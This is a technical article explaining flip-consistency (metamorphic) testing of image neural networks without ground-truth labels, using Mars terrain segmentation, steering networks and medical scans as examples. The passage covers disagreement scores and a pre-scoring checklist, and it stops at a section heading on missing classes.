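# Finding neural network failures without labels by comparing outputs on an image and its mirror image

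## Testing an image network without labels

Flip-consistency testing finds errors in an image-processing neural network without requiring the correct output for any test image. The tester runs the network on an image and on its mirror image, then compares the two outputs. For many tasks, the correct outputs must be related in a known way. For example, if a network should locate a rock on the left of a photograph, it should locate the same rock on the right of the mirror image. When the network's outputs break that rule, at least one of them is wrong. No person has to look at the images, so a computer can repeat the check on thousands of them and use the results to search for more images on which the network fails.

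A neural network can sort the ground in front of a Mars rover into sand, soil, bedrock and rocks. Mistakes can leave the rover stuck or damaged. A sand trap immobilised NASA's Spirit rover, and pointy rocks punctured the wheels of its successor Curiosity. Engineers would like to test such a network on many views of Mars, including awkward ones, but they cannot send a rover to collect them. Instead, they can use a simulator to render views from any position and orientation, then use a second network to make the renderings look like real photographs. Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, tested a Mars terrain network from a European Space Agency project on such images.

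A simulator may produce an image without the correct answer for it. PANGU, a simulator of planets and asteroids that the European Space Agency uses, renders detailed surfaces but does not directly output a map of which pixels are rock. Neither does SurRender, another space simulator. Attaoui and Pastore point out that adding such maps takes costly development, which a small company building a navigation component may be unable to afford. Simulators of scenes on Earth have the same limitation, because simulators tend to provide correct answers only for the task they were built for. For example, the flight simulator FlightGear produces no depth or slope maps, so testers cannot use it to check a network that estimates either.

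### Why correct answers are scarce

Testers call the correct output for an input its ground truth. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, treats ground truth as an ideal that always gives the right answer and that nobody can know in full except in trivial cases. In practice, a person or a simulator supplies it. A test oracle is, more broadly, any means of deciding whether an output is right or wrong, such as a stored answer or an expert looking at the screen. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting an oracle at an acceptable cost, or at all. ISO/IEC (2020), a joint publication of two international standards bodies, describes this problem as the main challenge in testing AI-based systems.

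The time a person needs to label an image depends heavily on what the network has to output. Fernández-Moreno, Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications*, collected labelling times from several well-known datasets. In the COCO collection of everyday photographs, naming what an image shows took a person 4.1 seconds on average, while marking the class of every pixel took 10.1 minutes. The street scenes in the Cityscapes dataset, which are larger and more crowded, took 90 minutes each. At those rates, labelling every pixel in 1,000 generated images would take roughly 170 to 1,500 hours.

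Software can save experts a lot of time by drafting labels for them to correct. In a study by Fernández-Moreno and colleagues, experts took 170 hours to label 82 microscope images of steel from scratch, but only 37 hours when they corrected machine-made drafts. That is still about 27 minutes of expert time per image. Skipping the corrections would save this time, but the tester would then be judging one network's output against another's, with neither checked by an expert.

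Sometimes the people who collect the images label only a fraction of them. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Global Rice Multi-Class Segmentation Dataset (RiceSEG)*, gathered nearly 50,000 photographs of rice fields and labelled 3,078. Images of Mars are even harder to label because few people know the terrain well. Swan, Atha and colleagues (2021), in *AI4MARS*, recruited volunteers through a citizen science website to label about 35,000 rover images for training, with roughly ten people working on each image. They wanted three experts to label each test image, but expert time was scarce and expensive, so they limited the test set to 323 images from Curiosity and 205 from two older rovers. The experts did not always mark the same pixels, especially for bedrock and big rocks. A later release, NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *AI4Mars* (2022), has about 50,000 images but still around 1,500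 expert labels.

Labeling images by hand is even less practical in an automated search for failures, because the search uses the results on one batch of images to decide which images to generate next. If a person had to label every batch, the computer would be idle most of the time.

### Checking a relation instead of an answer

Suppose a program that computes sines returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people could tell offhand whether that is right. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the tester can also run the program on π − 12, about −8.858, and compare the two results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the tester knows the program has a fault without knowing the true value of either sine.

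Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, give this sine check as the prototypical example of a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the correct output must change, if at all, when the input changes in a given way. Here the correct output must stay the same. The original input, 12, is the source test case, and π − 12 is the follow-up test case. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, stress that the relation is only a necessary condition for correctness, so a program can satisfy it and still be wrong. For example, a program that returned 0 for every input would pass the sine check.

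Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method and its name in *Metamorphic Testing*. Testers usually set aside a test once the program had passed it. The paper proposed building new tests from the passed ones, on the assumption that the program still had bugs. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. It is hard to confirm that a route through a large network is the shortest, but if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from a to b must equal the shortest distance from b to a. The program gave a plausible result, but swapping the endpoints exposed a bug that the researchers had planted. They noted that this check does not apply to a network of one-way roads. Such a rule, called a metamorphic relation, is specific to a task, and the tester has to know the task well enough to see when the rule holds.

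Segura and colleagues note that earlier work had already checked numerical programs against mathematical identities, and they credit the 1998 report with extending these checks to relations of any type, including inequalities. For instance, adding a keyword to a web search should not increase the number of results. Such relations are useful when labels are scarce because, as Terragni (2026) observes in *From Untestable to Testable*, a tester defines a relation once and can then apply it to any number of automatically generated inputs.

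A mirrored photograph fits the same pattern. The original photograph is the source image and the flipped copy is the follow-up image. What the tester needs is the output map, meaning the change that the flip should cause in the output. If *f* is a network that is always right, *T* is the flip and *M* is the output map, then for every image *x* to which the relation applies

$$f(T(x)) = M(f(x)).$$

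Flipping the image and then running the network should give the same result as running the network and then adjusting its output for the flip. With a real network, the two results often differ. We call the distance between them the disagreement, and we can calculate it from the two outputs alone.

### Three kinds of output

The output map depends on what the network produces. An image classifier outputs a class label, such as "cat". A mirrored cat is still a cat, so the output map leaves the label unchanged, and the tester checks whether the two labels match.

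For a driving network that outputs a steering angle, the output map reverses the sign, because a left-hand bend becomes a right-hand bend in the mirror image. A network that steers 12 degrees left on the source image should steer 12 degrees right on the follow-up image. If it steers only 5 degrees right, the disagreement is 7 degrees.

The Mars network outputs a segmentation mask, a picture of the same size as the input in which every pixel carries a class such as sand or bedrock. The output map mirrors the mask. Comparing two masks takes more than a subtraction, and the usual measure is mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For each class, the tester counts the pixels that both masks assign to the class and divides by the pixels that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average of these fractions over the classes. For two masks *A* and *B* and a list of *K* classes,

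$$\text{mIoU}(A, B) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{|A_k \cup B_k|}$$

where *A*ₖ is the set of pixels that mask *A* assigns to class *k*, *B*ₖ is the same for mask *B*, and the vertical bars count pixels. Attaoui and Pastore define the measure for the case in which one mask is the ground truth. The top of the fraction then counts the pixels that the network correctly assigns to the class, and the bottom adds the pixels that it wrongly assigns to the class and those that it wrongly assigns elsewhere. The result runs from 0, for no overlap at all, to 1 for identical masks. A class that appears in neither mask would give zero divided by zero, so the tester normally leaves it out of the average.

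Averaging over classes matters when one class covers most of the picture. If an image has 90 pixels of sand and 10 of rock, a network that outputs sand everywhere gets 90% of the pixels right. But its score is 90/100 for sand and 0/10 for rock, so the mIoU is only 0.45. If the network also marked half of the rock correctly, the share of correct pixels would rise only to 95%, while the mIoU would rise to about 0.72. For a rover that has to avoid rocks, the mIoU is much closer to what the engineers care about.

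The formula gives the same value when *A* and *B* are swapped, so it can also compare two masks when neither is known to be right. To check their volunteers' masks, Swan and colleagues scored each one by its average overlap with the other masks of the same image, then prioritized the lowest-scoring fifth for manual review. A preliminary look suggested that low agreement was associated with poor quality. In flip-consistency testing, the two masks are the mirrored source prediction and the prediction on the mirrored image, and their mIoU is the flip agreement.

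### A verdict on one image, or a number to optimise

A search algorithm looks for inputs that do well on a number called the fitness. In the Mars case, each candidate input is a set of simulator settings, such as the position and orientation of the rover. For each candidate in a starting batch, the simulator renders an image, the network processes it, and a formula turns the result into a fitness. The algorithm favours the candidates with the best fitness, mixes their settings, changes some values at random, and tests the new batch in the same way, repeating this until its budget runs out. NSGA-II, the algorithm that Attaoui and Pastore used, can work with several fitnesses at once, so it can look for images that are both hard for the network and different from one another. With ground truth, the fitness can be the mIoU between prediction and truth, which the search tries to minimise. Attaoui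 and Pastore's method, ORBIT, can minimise flip agreement instead.

This use of a metamorphic relation differs from the one in the sine example, where the test fails if the relation does not hold. A pass-or-fail result works well enough for class labels but poorly for masks. A mask for an image of 513 by 513 pixels contains about 263,000 class assignments, and a single stray pixel at the edge of a rock is enough to break strict equality. To get a usable pass-or-fail result, the tester has to pick a threshold, such as a flip agreement of 0.8, and be ready to explain why 0.79 is a failure and 0.81 is not.

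A fitness function doesn't need a threshold. It only has to rank the candidates usefully, so that an image with an agreement of 0.5 is a more promising place to look for failures than one with 0.7. Barr and colleagues also define oracles that return a number from 0 to 1 instead of true or false. Flip agreement has the same range, but it is not the probability that the network is right.

Errors also affect the two uses differently. A wrong verdict on an image means a false alarm or a missed failure. A fitness can be wrong about many individual images and still steer the search well, provided that low agreement usually goes with bad predictions. But a search favours extreme values, so if some harmless feature of an image lowers the agreement, the search may fill its results with images that have that feature.

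That risk largely determines the order of work. The tester first chooses a transformation whose correct effect on the output is known, then decides how to score the disagreement. Next, the tester validates the score on whatever labelled images exist, even if there are only a few hundred, by checking that low agreement goes with large errors. The tester then runs the search, and a person sorts the images it returns into real failures and false alarms.

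## Choosing a transformation that the task and the network allow

When a network's outputs on an image and its mirror image disagree, a tester can conclude that the network has made a mistake worth knowing about only if two assumptions hold. The task assumption is that mirroring the image changes the correct output exactly as the output map describes. If it doesn't, even a perfect network's outputs would disagree. The network assumption is that the network can fairly be expected to handle mirrored images. If this assumption fails, the mistake is still real, but it may affect only the mirror image, which the network will never receive from a camera, while the output on the original image is fine.

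It helps to check the task assumption and the network assumption separately, because their failures need different fixes. If the task assumption fails, the tester can change the output map or leave some images out. More training is usually the fix when the network assumption fails.

### When the correct output flips with the image

The task assumption is that *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *M*(*f*(*x*)) for every image *x* in the test, where, as before, *f* gives the correct output, *T* is the flip and *M* is the output map. This formula doesn't involve the network's outputs, so the tester can check it before running anything, by asking what output a careful expert would give for the mirrored image. Even rare exceptions matter, because a search for disagreement tends to pick them out.

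Mars terrain segmentation allows mirroring because the definitions of sand, soil, bedrock and rock do not depend on left or right. An expert who labelled the mirrored photograph would therefore draw the mirrored mask, apart from some variation at the edges.

Mirroring also suits lane keeping if the camera is in the middle of the vehicle. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor that runs flip checks on a vehicle's camera images while it drives. Its output map negates the steering angle, which the paper justifies by assuming a centred front camera. Suppose instead that the camera sits half a metre to the left of the middle, and the car is driving down the exact centre of a straight lane. The correct steering angle is zero, and the centre of the lane appears half a metre to the camera's right. In the mirror image, it appears half a metre to the camera's left. With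 the camera in the same position on the car, that view would mean the car had drifted a metre to the right, so the correct output is to steer left. The check still expects zero, because negating zero gives zero, so a perfect network fails it.

*Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the same problem in training. Its driving network learned from a centre camera and two side cameras. To balance left and right turns, the developers flipped half of the centre images at random and negated their steering angles. They did not flip the side images, because a flip turns a left-hand viewpoint into a right-hand one and makes the steering correction wrong. If the side cameras are placed symmetrically, a tester could treat a flipped left-camera image as a right-camera image, but this is a different relation and works only for a network that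 accepts both views.

Traffic rules can also break the symmetry. Ayerdi and colleagues warn that their flip relation is not valid for overtaking, because drivers can usually overtake from one side only. Lane keeping on a two-way road has a milder form of this problem. Where traffic keeps right, the mirror image shows the car in the oncoming lane, and the correct response may be to leave that lane. No such rule applied to one of the vehicles in the *MARMOT* experiments, a small rover that followed a track between strips of coloured tape.

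Mirroring does not work for text, because a mirrored word is usually not a word. It can work for arrows if the output map mirrors the marking's position and swaps the left and right class names, since a flipped right arrow is a left arrow. *CeyMo* (2021), a dataset of road markings, has fewer left arrows than right arrows, so it flipped images of right arrows to make more left ones. It did not flip any image with a cycle-lane, bus-lane or "slow" marking, because those markings would lose their meaning. A tester can likewise run the flip check only on images without such markings.

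In traffic sign recognition, wrongly assuming that images can be flipped can reduce accuracy. In *CURE-TSR* (2017), adding flipped signs to the training data lowered average accuracy by more than 6.5%, partly because the no-stopping and no-parking signs look similar. The no-parking sign, unlike the no-stopping sign, changes when mirrored, and a network trained on it in both orientations can learn to confuse the two.

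#### Left and right in the body

Medical scans are a harder case because the choice depends on whether the labels distinguish left from right. In *Scaling nnU-Net for CBCT Segmentation*, Isensee, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) trained a network to mark jaw bones, nerves and individually numbered teeth in three-dimensional scans. Their software normally mirrors the training scans along every axis. When they switched off left-right mirroring, the average Dice score (an overlap measure from 0 to 1, like the mIoU) rose from 0.74 to 0.91 on the 63 scans with a full view of the teeth, and from 0.82 to 0.86 on all 480 scans. Switching off mirroring along the other axes as well made the results slightly worse.

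Isensee and colleagues explain that mirroring usually does no harm in other parts of the body, because a network can tell left from right by the placement of the organs. The jaw has few such cues. *TotalSegmentator MRI* (2024) covers 80 structures across the body, but it also dropped mirroring because the model could not properly tell left structures from right ones.

These problems arose in training, but they also affect testing. If the output map mirrors the mask but keeps the class names, it requires a tooth from the left side of the jaw to remain a "left" tooth after the flip, although it now looks like a right one. For a nearly symmetric body part, the map should also swap the names. *Mirror, mirror on the wall, tell me, is the error small?* (Yang and Patras, 2015) does this for models that locate points on faces and bodies. In an image of width *w*, its map moves a point from horizontal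 position *x* to *w* − *x*, then renames it, so that a left eye becomes a right eye.

Swapping the left and right labels is harder to justify for the abdomen. A mirrored scan shows the liver on the wrong side, so the kidney next to it could be labelled as the right kidney, because it is on the liver's side, or as the left, because of its position in the image. Unless the labelling rules cover this case, a transformation that does not exchange left and right is a better choice.

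### Mirrored photographs are slightly unusual photographs

Even when the correct output is clear, a mirrored photograph may differ from anything in the training data. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) measured the difference by training a network to tell original photographs from flipped ones. On Instagram pictures of people, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

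Some of that success came from traces near the corners of the images, where JPEG compression can be asymmetric. Cropping the images at random removed the most obvious traces and lowered the accuracy to 80%. Leaving out pictures with text lowered it to 74%. The remaining clues included watches, which people typically wear on the left wrist, and shirts, which tend to button on the same side. A separate network reached 81% on portraits, where about twice as many people parted their hair from left to right as the other way. On a more general collection of photographs, the networks trained on Instagram pictures did only a little better than chance, at 55% to 59%.

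Lin and colleagues call a collection of images symmetric if every image is as likely to occur in it as its mirror image. In their notation, with **D** for the distribution of the images, **D**(*x*) = **D**(*T*(*x*)). This condition is different from the task assumption, which is that flipping an image doesn't change its correct label. A flipped picture of a man still shows a man, but it is a little less typical if his shirt now buttons on the wrong side. The asymmetry matters for the network assumption because a network may do worse on pictures that are less like its training data.

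Rocks and sand have no buttons or lettering, so Mars images are probably closer to symmetric than Instagram photos. But that depends on how the rover collected them. If it usually drove with the sun on its left, most shadows in the training data would fall to the right, and mirroring the images would make them fall to the left.

Compression traces also affect where in the pipeline to flip the image. Lin and colleagues analysed whether flipping an image before a processing step gives the same result as flipping it afterwards. The results differ for some image sizes with JPEG compression, and also with demosaicing, the step in which a camera reconstructs full colour from a sensor that records one colour per pixel. When the two steps are combined, the results differ for all sizes. The safest choice is therefore to flip the finished image, just before it enters the network.

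In ORBIT, Attaoui and Pastore flip the realistic image that a second network produces from the simulator's rendering. If they flipped the rendering instead, the second network would have to produce another realistic image, perhaps with slightly different stones. Any disagreement between the terrain network's outputs could then come from asymmetries in either network.

### Whether the network should cope with mirror images

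Ayerdi and colleagues give a workable criterion for the network assumption, counting a follow-up image as valid if the system is expected to handle it in a specific way. Images that would never occur in operation tend to produce high disagreement of no practical use. They admit that the output on the original image may be right even when the output on the flipped one is wrong. But they argue that a large disagreement still suggests the network is unreliable on such images, because the flipped image comes from the original and usually resembles it. This is reasonable for a tape-marked track, where a mirrored left-hand bend looks like any other right-hand bend. It would be much less reasonable for a network trained only on left-hand bends.

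Attaoui and Pastore took the Mars network from their earlier work, where it had not trained on flipped images. They worried that flipping alone would easily make the network fail, and that the search would then collect images whose mirror images happened to be difficult. So they trained a copy of the network for 20 more epochs, or passes through the training data, with half of the images flipped, and used this copy instead of the original to compute flip agreement. They add that a network already trained with flips, as many are, does not need this step.

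The retrained copy makes the network assumption more plausible, but low flip agreement now shows only that the copy is wrong on the image or on its mirror image. The engineers still have to infer whether the original network is wrong on the image. The two networks share most of their training, so they probably fail on many of the same scenes, but the extra epochs may have fixed some of the original's failures and introduced others.

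One of Attaoui and Pastore's comparisons shows that this can happen. When they trained the original network for another 100 epochs on only its old training data, its average mIoU on the test set stayed at 0.49. But the mIoU at the fifth percentile, among the worst images, rose from 0.01 to 0.17, while the third quartile fell from 0.77 to 0.63. The spread of errors changed substantially even though the average did not. Training for 20 epochs should change less than training for 100, but the flipped images are also new to the network.

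To get around this problem, the engineers can deploy the retrained copy if it is at least as accurate as the original on ordinary images. Or they can run the original network on each image the search returns and judge that output. All the flip searches in the ORBIT study used the retrained copy, so they do not show how much the retraining helped.

### Training on flips does not guarantee agreement

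A flip check can still find errors after this retraining, at least in image classifiers, even though the network has learned to treat an image and its mirror image alike. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, compared two classifiers of small everyday images, one trained with flips and one without. They found no meaningful difference in how well disagreement exposed the classifiers' errors.

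Their explanation is that training on flipped images does not force a network to give the same output for both versions of an image. Training rewards the network for classifying a cat correctly and, separately, for classifying the flipped cat correctly, but it never compares the two outputs. The network may learn the two versions as different examples of the same class. It will get both versions of an easy image right, so its outputs will agree. On a difficult image, there is no particular reason for it to make the same mistake on both versions.

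Yang and Patras found the same pattern when locating body joints. They trained two methods that were not neural networks on both original and mirrored images, then tested them on 1,000 sports photographs. One method located 55.6% of the joints correctly on the original photographs and 56.0% on the mirrored ones. The other located 61.6% and 61.4%. Mirroring barely changed average accuracy, but a method's predictions for a photograph and its mirror image could still be far apart. For wrists, the distance between the two predictions was about 18% of body size for one method and 20% for the other.

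Measurements inside networks also suggest that training on transformed images makes a network only partly symmetric. *SEIS* (2026) scores how well a network's internal layers preserve information about geometric changes to the image. Training with affine transformations, which include flips, rotations and shears, raised one such score from about 0.45 to about 0.62. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) compared training on flipped images with using networks that are exactly symmetric by design. As the training set grew, the benefits of the two moved in opposite directions, so the flipped images must do something other than make the network symmetric.

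Bahat and colleagues' result eases the worry that ORBIT's retraining would make the check miss failures. But their classifier trained without flips did just as well, so the retraining may not have been needed. Their classifier and ORBIT's terrain network may not be comparable, though. Everyday photographs already show cars and animals facing both ways, so a classifier learns from both directions even if nobody flips an image. Also, a classifier gives one answer per image, while a terrain network has to get the boundaries right across the whole mask. For a new network, it is easy to test whether the retraining is needed by computing flip agreement on labelled images with and without it.

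### A network that always agrees with itself

Some networks do agree with themselves on every image, and the flip check is useless for them. A common way to squeeze some extra accuracy out of a network is to run it on an image and on its mirror image, undo the flip in the second output, and average the two. If *h* is the original network, the averaged network *a* is

$$a(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[h(x) + M(h(T(x)))\right].$$

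Flipping twice restores the original, so *T*(*T*(*x*)) = *x* and *M*(*M*(*y*)) = *y*. For steering angles and for class probabilities, applying *M* to an average also gives the same result as averaging after applying *M*. Now run the averaged network on the mirror image:

$$a(T(x)) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[h(T(x)) + M(h(x))\right].$$

And apply the output map to its output on the original image:

$$M(a(x)) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[M(h(x)) + h(T(x))\right].$$

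The two right-hand sides contain the same terms in a different order, so the disagreement is zero for every image, whether or not *h* performs well.

Suppose that a driving network *h* steers 30 degrees left whatever the camera shows. An ordinary flip check detects this failure, because the output on the mirror image should be 30 degrees right and is 60 degrees off. Averaging the output on the image with the reversed output on the mirror image combines 30 degrees left with 30 degrees right, which gives zero. The averaged network therefore passes every flip check, even though it steers straight ahead on every image, including images of hairpin bends.

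*A mirror-Unet architecture for PET/CT lesion segmentation* (2023) describes a system that uses such averaging to find lesions in medical scans, combining its predictions over mirrored copies along all axes. Flipping a scan therefore just flips the system's output, apart from small differences in how the software cuts the scan into overlapping patches. The system's mean Dice score on a preliminary test set of five studies was 0.54, so it made many errors that a flip check would have missed.

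A network can also have the symmetry built in. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image. *Use of symmetric kernels for convolutional neural networks* (2018) shows that if the left and right columns of every 3-by-3 grid are equal, flipping the image flips the result of each layer. A final step then pools the results over all positions, which removes the left-right order, so both images get identical class probabilities.

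In *Flopping for FLOPs*, Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025) built larger networks with this property by separating internal features that stay the same under a flip from those that change sign, and passing only the unchanging features to the final layer. Their most accurate fully symmetric network classified 84.4% of ImageNet validation images correctly, against 84.6% for the ordinary version. The symmetric network therefore misclassified about one image in six, though it always gave an image and its mirror image the same label. Each of these mistakes is a consistent error, a wrong output that the network repeats, suitably transformed, on the follow-up image.

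Ordinary networks fall somewhere in between. Bökman and colleagues cite several studies in which networks trained on symmetric data became approximately symmetric without any special design. The closer a network comes to exact symmetry, the more of its errors will be consistent across the two images. If the symmetry comes from averaging, the tester can easily switch the averaging off and compare *h*(*x*) with *M*(*h*(*T*(*x*))), both of which the system already computes. As with ORBIT's copy, the tester is then scoring something other than the deployed system, and some of the disagreements will be harmless because the averaging cancels them out. If the symmetry is built into the network's design, the tester has to use a different transformation.

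### Why ORBIT kept flips and noise

Earlier work on testing image networks used many transformations, and Attaoui and Pastore rejected most of them. They excluded changes to blur, brightness and contrast because captured images may not be expected to vary in quality. They excluded rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting because the camera's configuration may not change in the field. They also excluded weather effects, such as artificial rain, because these may make no sense in some settings, such as Mars. They kept horizontal flips and Gaussian noise, which adds a small random amount to each pixel, because developers in many fields already train networks with both.

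These objections concern the network assumption. Rotation satisfies the task assumption, since the correct mask for a rotated photograph is the rotated mask. But a fixed camera may never take such a photograph, and engineers would learn little from a failure on it. Although no camera takes mirrored photographs either, a mirrored Mars landscape looks like another Mars landscape, with a level horizon and the same camera height, whereas a strongly tilted one looks like the result of an accident. Rovers do lean on slopes, so small rotations might be fair for some of them. Attaoui and Pastore were looking for transformations that work across applications, and did not claim that the others never work.

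Other systems need other transformations. Ayerdi and colleagues used lower brightness, higher contrast, noise and blur alongside flips, after tuning the strength of each to what the driving network should tolerate. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that search for similar images, partly on data from an industrial partner. Simulated weather was among its best transformations because it caused many failures and still looked realistic.

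De Silva and colleagues also describe how hard it is to choose a transformation's strength. If a transformation destroys the object's category, the failure is not the model's fault, and if it changes almost nothing, the test is trivial. Flips avoid this problem because they have no strength to set. They also move pixels without altering them, while a rotation has to estimate new pixel values and leaves empty corners. Noise does need a strength, and Attaoui and Pastore used a variance of 0.1. As with flips, they scored a copy of the network that they had retrained for 20 epochs, this time on images, half of them noisy. Noise does not swap left and right, so the correct output stays the same and a tester can use it on images of text, traffic signs and kidneys.

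### Checks before scoring

A tester can run most of these checks in a day or two. Only some of them need labels, and a few hundred labelled images are enough for those.

1. **Look for handedness in the task.** Go through the list of output classes and mark any that mention left or right or have a mirrored partner. Then look through a sample of images for text, arrows, one-sided traffic rules and off-centre cameras. Change the output map or filter out the affected images.

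2. **Label some mirrored images afresh.** Give a person a few dozen mirrored images without the original labels, and compare the answers with the mirrored labels. Differences beyond the usual disagreement between labellers mean that the output map is wrong.

3. **Apply the flip and the output map twice.** Both should return exactly what went in. This does not catch every slip, so also check where a single column ends up. If the columns of an image of width *w* are numbered from 0, column *i* must move to *w* − 1 − *i*. Using *w* − *i* shifts a mask by one pixel and lowers the agreement on every thin object.

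4. **Test the preprocessing on its own.** Henderson and Izquierdo (2015), in *Reflection Invariance*, found that a standard blurring function gave different results on many mirrored images when it calculated with 32-bit numbers. With 64-bit numbers, all of their test images passed. They also tried a website that guesses people's ages and got lower ages for two mirrored portraits. The face detector had drawn slightly smaller boxes around the mirrored faces, so the age-guessing network may not have been at fault.

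5. **Reset any memory.** Some driving networks carry information over from earlier frames. Ayerdi and colleagues advise keeping two separate memories for such a network, one for the original images and one for the flipped ones. Otherwise each flipped frame affects the output on the next real one.

6. **Compare accuracy on original and mirrored images.** Use the labelled test set and its mirrored labels. If accuracy drops clearly on the mirrored images, retrain a copy or choose another transformation. Similar averages are necessary but, as Yang and Patras's joints show, they do not mean that the outputs match image by image.

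7. **If there are no labels, compare uncertainty.** Tambon, Antoniol and Khomh (2021), in *HOMRS*, judge a transformation by how uncertain it makes the network across a whole dataset. They run the network several times on each image while randomly switching off some of its neurons, then average the results. If flipping makes the network much less certain on most images, it is probably not ready for a flip check.

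8. **Rule out built-in agreement.** Ask the developers whether the system averages over flips or has a symmetric design. Then run it on images of random pixels. An ordinary network will disagree with itself at least slightly on some of them. If the disagreement is zero every time, apart from rounding, the symmetry is probably built in.

9. **Compare the scored network with the deployed one.** If they differ, run both on the labelled images and count how many of the deployed network's worst failures are also among the worst failures of the copy. If few are, a search guided by the copy will mostly find the copy's problems.

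## Scoring the disagreement and knowing what the score proves

A disagreement score reduces a network's two outputs to one number. Both the formula and what the score proves depend on the type of output. A gap of 7 degrees between two steering angles proves that the two errors total at least 7 degrees. A large gap between two sets of class probabilities may prove nothing, though it can still be a useful warning. In the formulas below, *h* is the network under test, *f* gives the correct output, *T* is the flip and *M* is the output map.

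### Class labels and probabilities

The simplest score for a classifier is 0 if the image and its mirror image get the same label, and 1 if they don't. The average over a test set is the disagreement rate. *Mirror-Fusion Attention for Reflection-Aware Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) reports the opposite figure, the share of images whose predictions stay the same. For chest X-rays, which can show several conditions at once, it uses a strict standard and counts an image as consistent only if the whole set of predicted conditions is unchanged.

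Comparing labels ignores how sure the network was. Before it picks a label, a classifier gives every class a probability. Bahat and colleagues compare all of these probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *p*ₖ(*x*) is the probability that the network gives to class *k* on image *x*, the score is

$$D_{KL} = \sum_k p_k(x) \ln \frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(T(x))}.$$

The score is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it has no upper limit. For example, a classifier with only two classes, cat and dog, might lower the probability of "cat" from 0.6 to 0.4 when an image is flipped. The label changes, but the KL divergence is only 0.08. On another image, the probability might fall from 0.99 to 0.6, which leaves the label unchanged but gives a KL divergence of 0.46. A search guided by KL divergence would rank the second image higher, although only the first one proves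 that the network gave a wrong label.

The order of the two outputs also matters. If the second image's probabilities went from 0.6 to 0.99 instead, the score would be 1.18. Bahat and colleagues put the original image first. They report that other measures behave similarly, including squared distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of KL. To detect errors, they reject any image whose score is above a threshold. A tester should set this threshold separately for each classifier, because some classifiers give more extreme probabilities than others.

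### Steering angles

For a driving network that outputs a steering angle *s*, Ayerdi and colleagues use the distance between the negated source angle and the angle on the flipped image:

$$d = |-s(x) - s(T(x))|.$$

With left as negative, the earlier example of 12 degrees left and 5 degrees right gives |12 − 5| = 7. A tester can easily forget to negate the source angle and compute |−12 − 5| = 17 instead. Worse, the same mistake gives a score of 0 to a network that steers 12 degrees left on both images, when its real disagreement is 24 degrees.

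Ayerdi and colleagues score a live video stream, where one bad frame may not matter, so they add up the scores of the last few frames, weighting the most recent by 1, the one before it by 1/2, the next by 1/3, and so on. The weights add up to more than 1, so the result is no longer an angle in degrees. Their alarm threshold is a multiple of the highest score on the training data. A tester working with separate images can skip the weighted sum.

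A search that minimises its fitness needs a number that falls as the disagreement grows. For steering angles under added noise, Attaoui and Pastore suggest 1/(*d* + 1), where *d* is the disagreement, and the same formula works for flips. A disagreement of 0 scores 1, and one of 7 degrees scores 0.125. In radians, the same 7 degrees would score about 0.89. The unit doesn't change the ranking of the images, but it does change any threshold on the score.

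### Boxes and masks

Some networks draw a box around an object. *Forehead ROI Localization under Real-World Imaging Degradations via Cross-View Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) checks a network that finds foreheads in photographs. A box has a left edge *x*₁, a right edge *x*₂, a top *y*₁ and a bottom *y*₂. In an image of width *W*, the paper maps the box from the flipped image back to

$$(W - x_2,\; y_1,\; W - x_1,\; y_2).$$

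Mirroring the image swaps the left and right edges of a box. The score is the intersection over union of the two boxes. The paper also rejects a prediction if the centres of the two boxes are too far apart.

For a segmentation network, the score is the flip agreement,

$$\text{mIoU}\big(M(h(x)),\, h(T(x))\big),$$

where *M* mirrors the source mask. Attaoui and Pastore describe the mirrored source mask as playing the role of the ground truth, although nobody has checked that it is right.

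To work through the formula, suppose the network labels a four-pixel source strip *rock, rock, sand, sand* and labels the mirrored strip *sand, rock, rock, rock*.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source prediction after mirroring | sand | sand | rock | rock |
| Prediction on the mirrored strip | sand | rock | rock | rock |

Both masks have sand at pixel 1, and at least one has sand at pixels 1 and 2, so the overlap for sand is 1/2. Both have rock at pixels 3 and 4, and at least one has rock at pixels 2, 3 and 4, so the overlap for rock is 2/3. The flip agreement is the average of 1/2 and 2/3, or about 0.58. The masks match on three of the four pixels, so counting matching pixels would have given 0.75.

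### Why small classes count for so much

Attaoui and Pastore chose mIoU over a pixel count because it gives a rare class as much weight as a common one. In a mask with 800 pixels of soil, 190 of sand and 10 of rock, changing ten soil pixels to sand lowers the agreement to 0.98, while changing all ten rock pixels to soil lowers it to 0.66.

The weighting protects small classes, but not small objects within a class. Suppose an image contains a boulder of 5,000 pixels and a stone of 50, both in the class "rock". Missing the stone lowers the overlap for rock by only 1%. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Berman and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem size imbalance. It gets worse when a benchmark pools the pixels of all its images before computing the mIoU, as many do. In one street dataset, the front wheel of a nearby car covers about 600,000 pixels, while a whole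 car in another image covers about 1,000. Scoring each image separately, which a search has to do anyway, keeps the large car in one image from outweighing the small car in another.

### Classes that are missing from a mask

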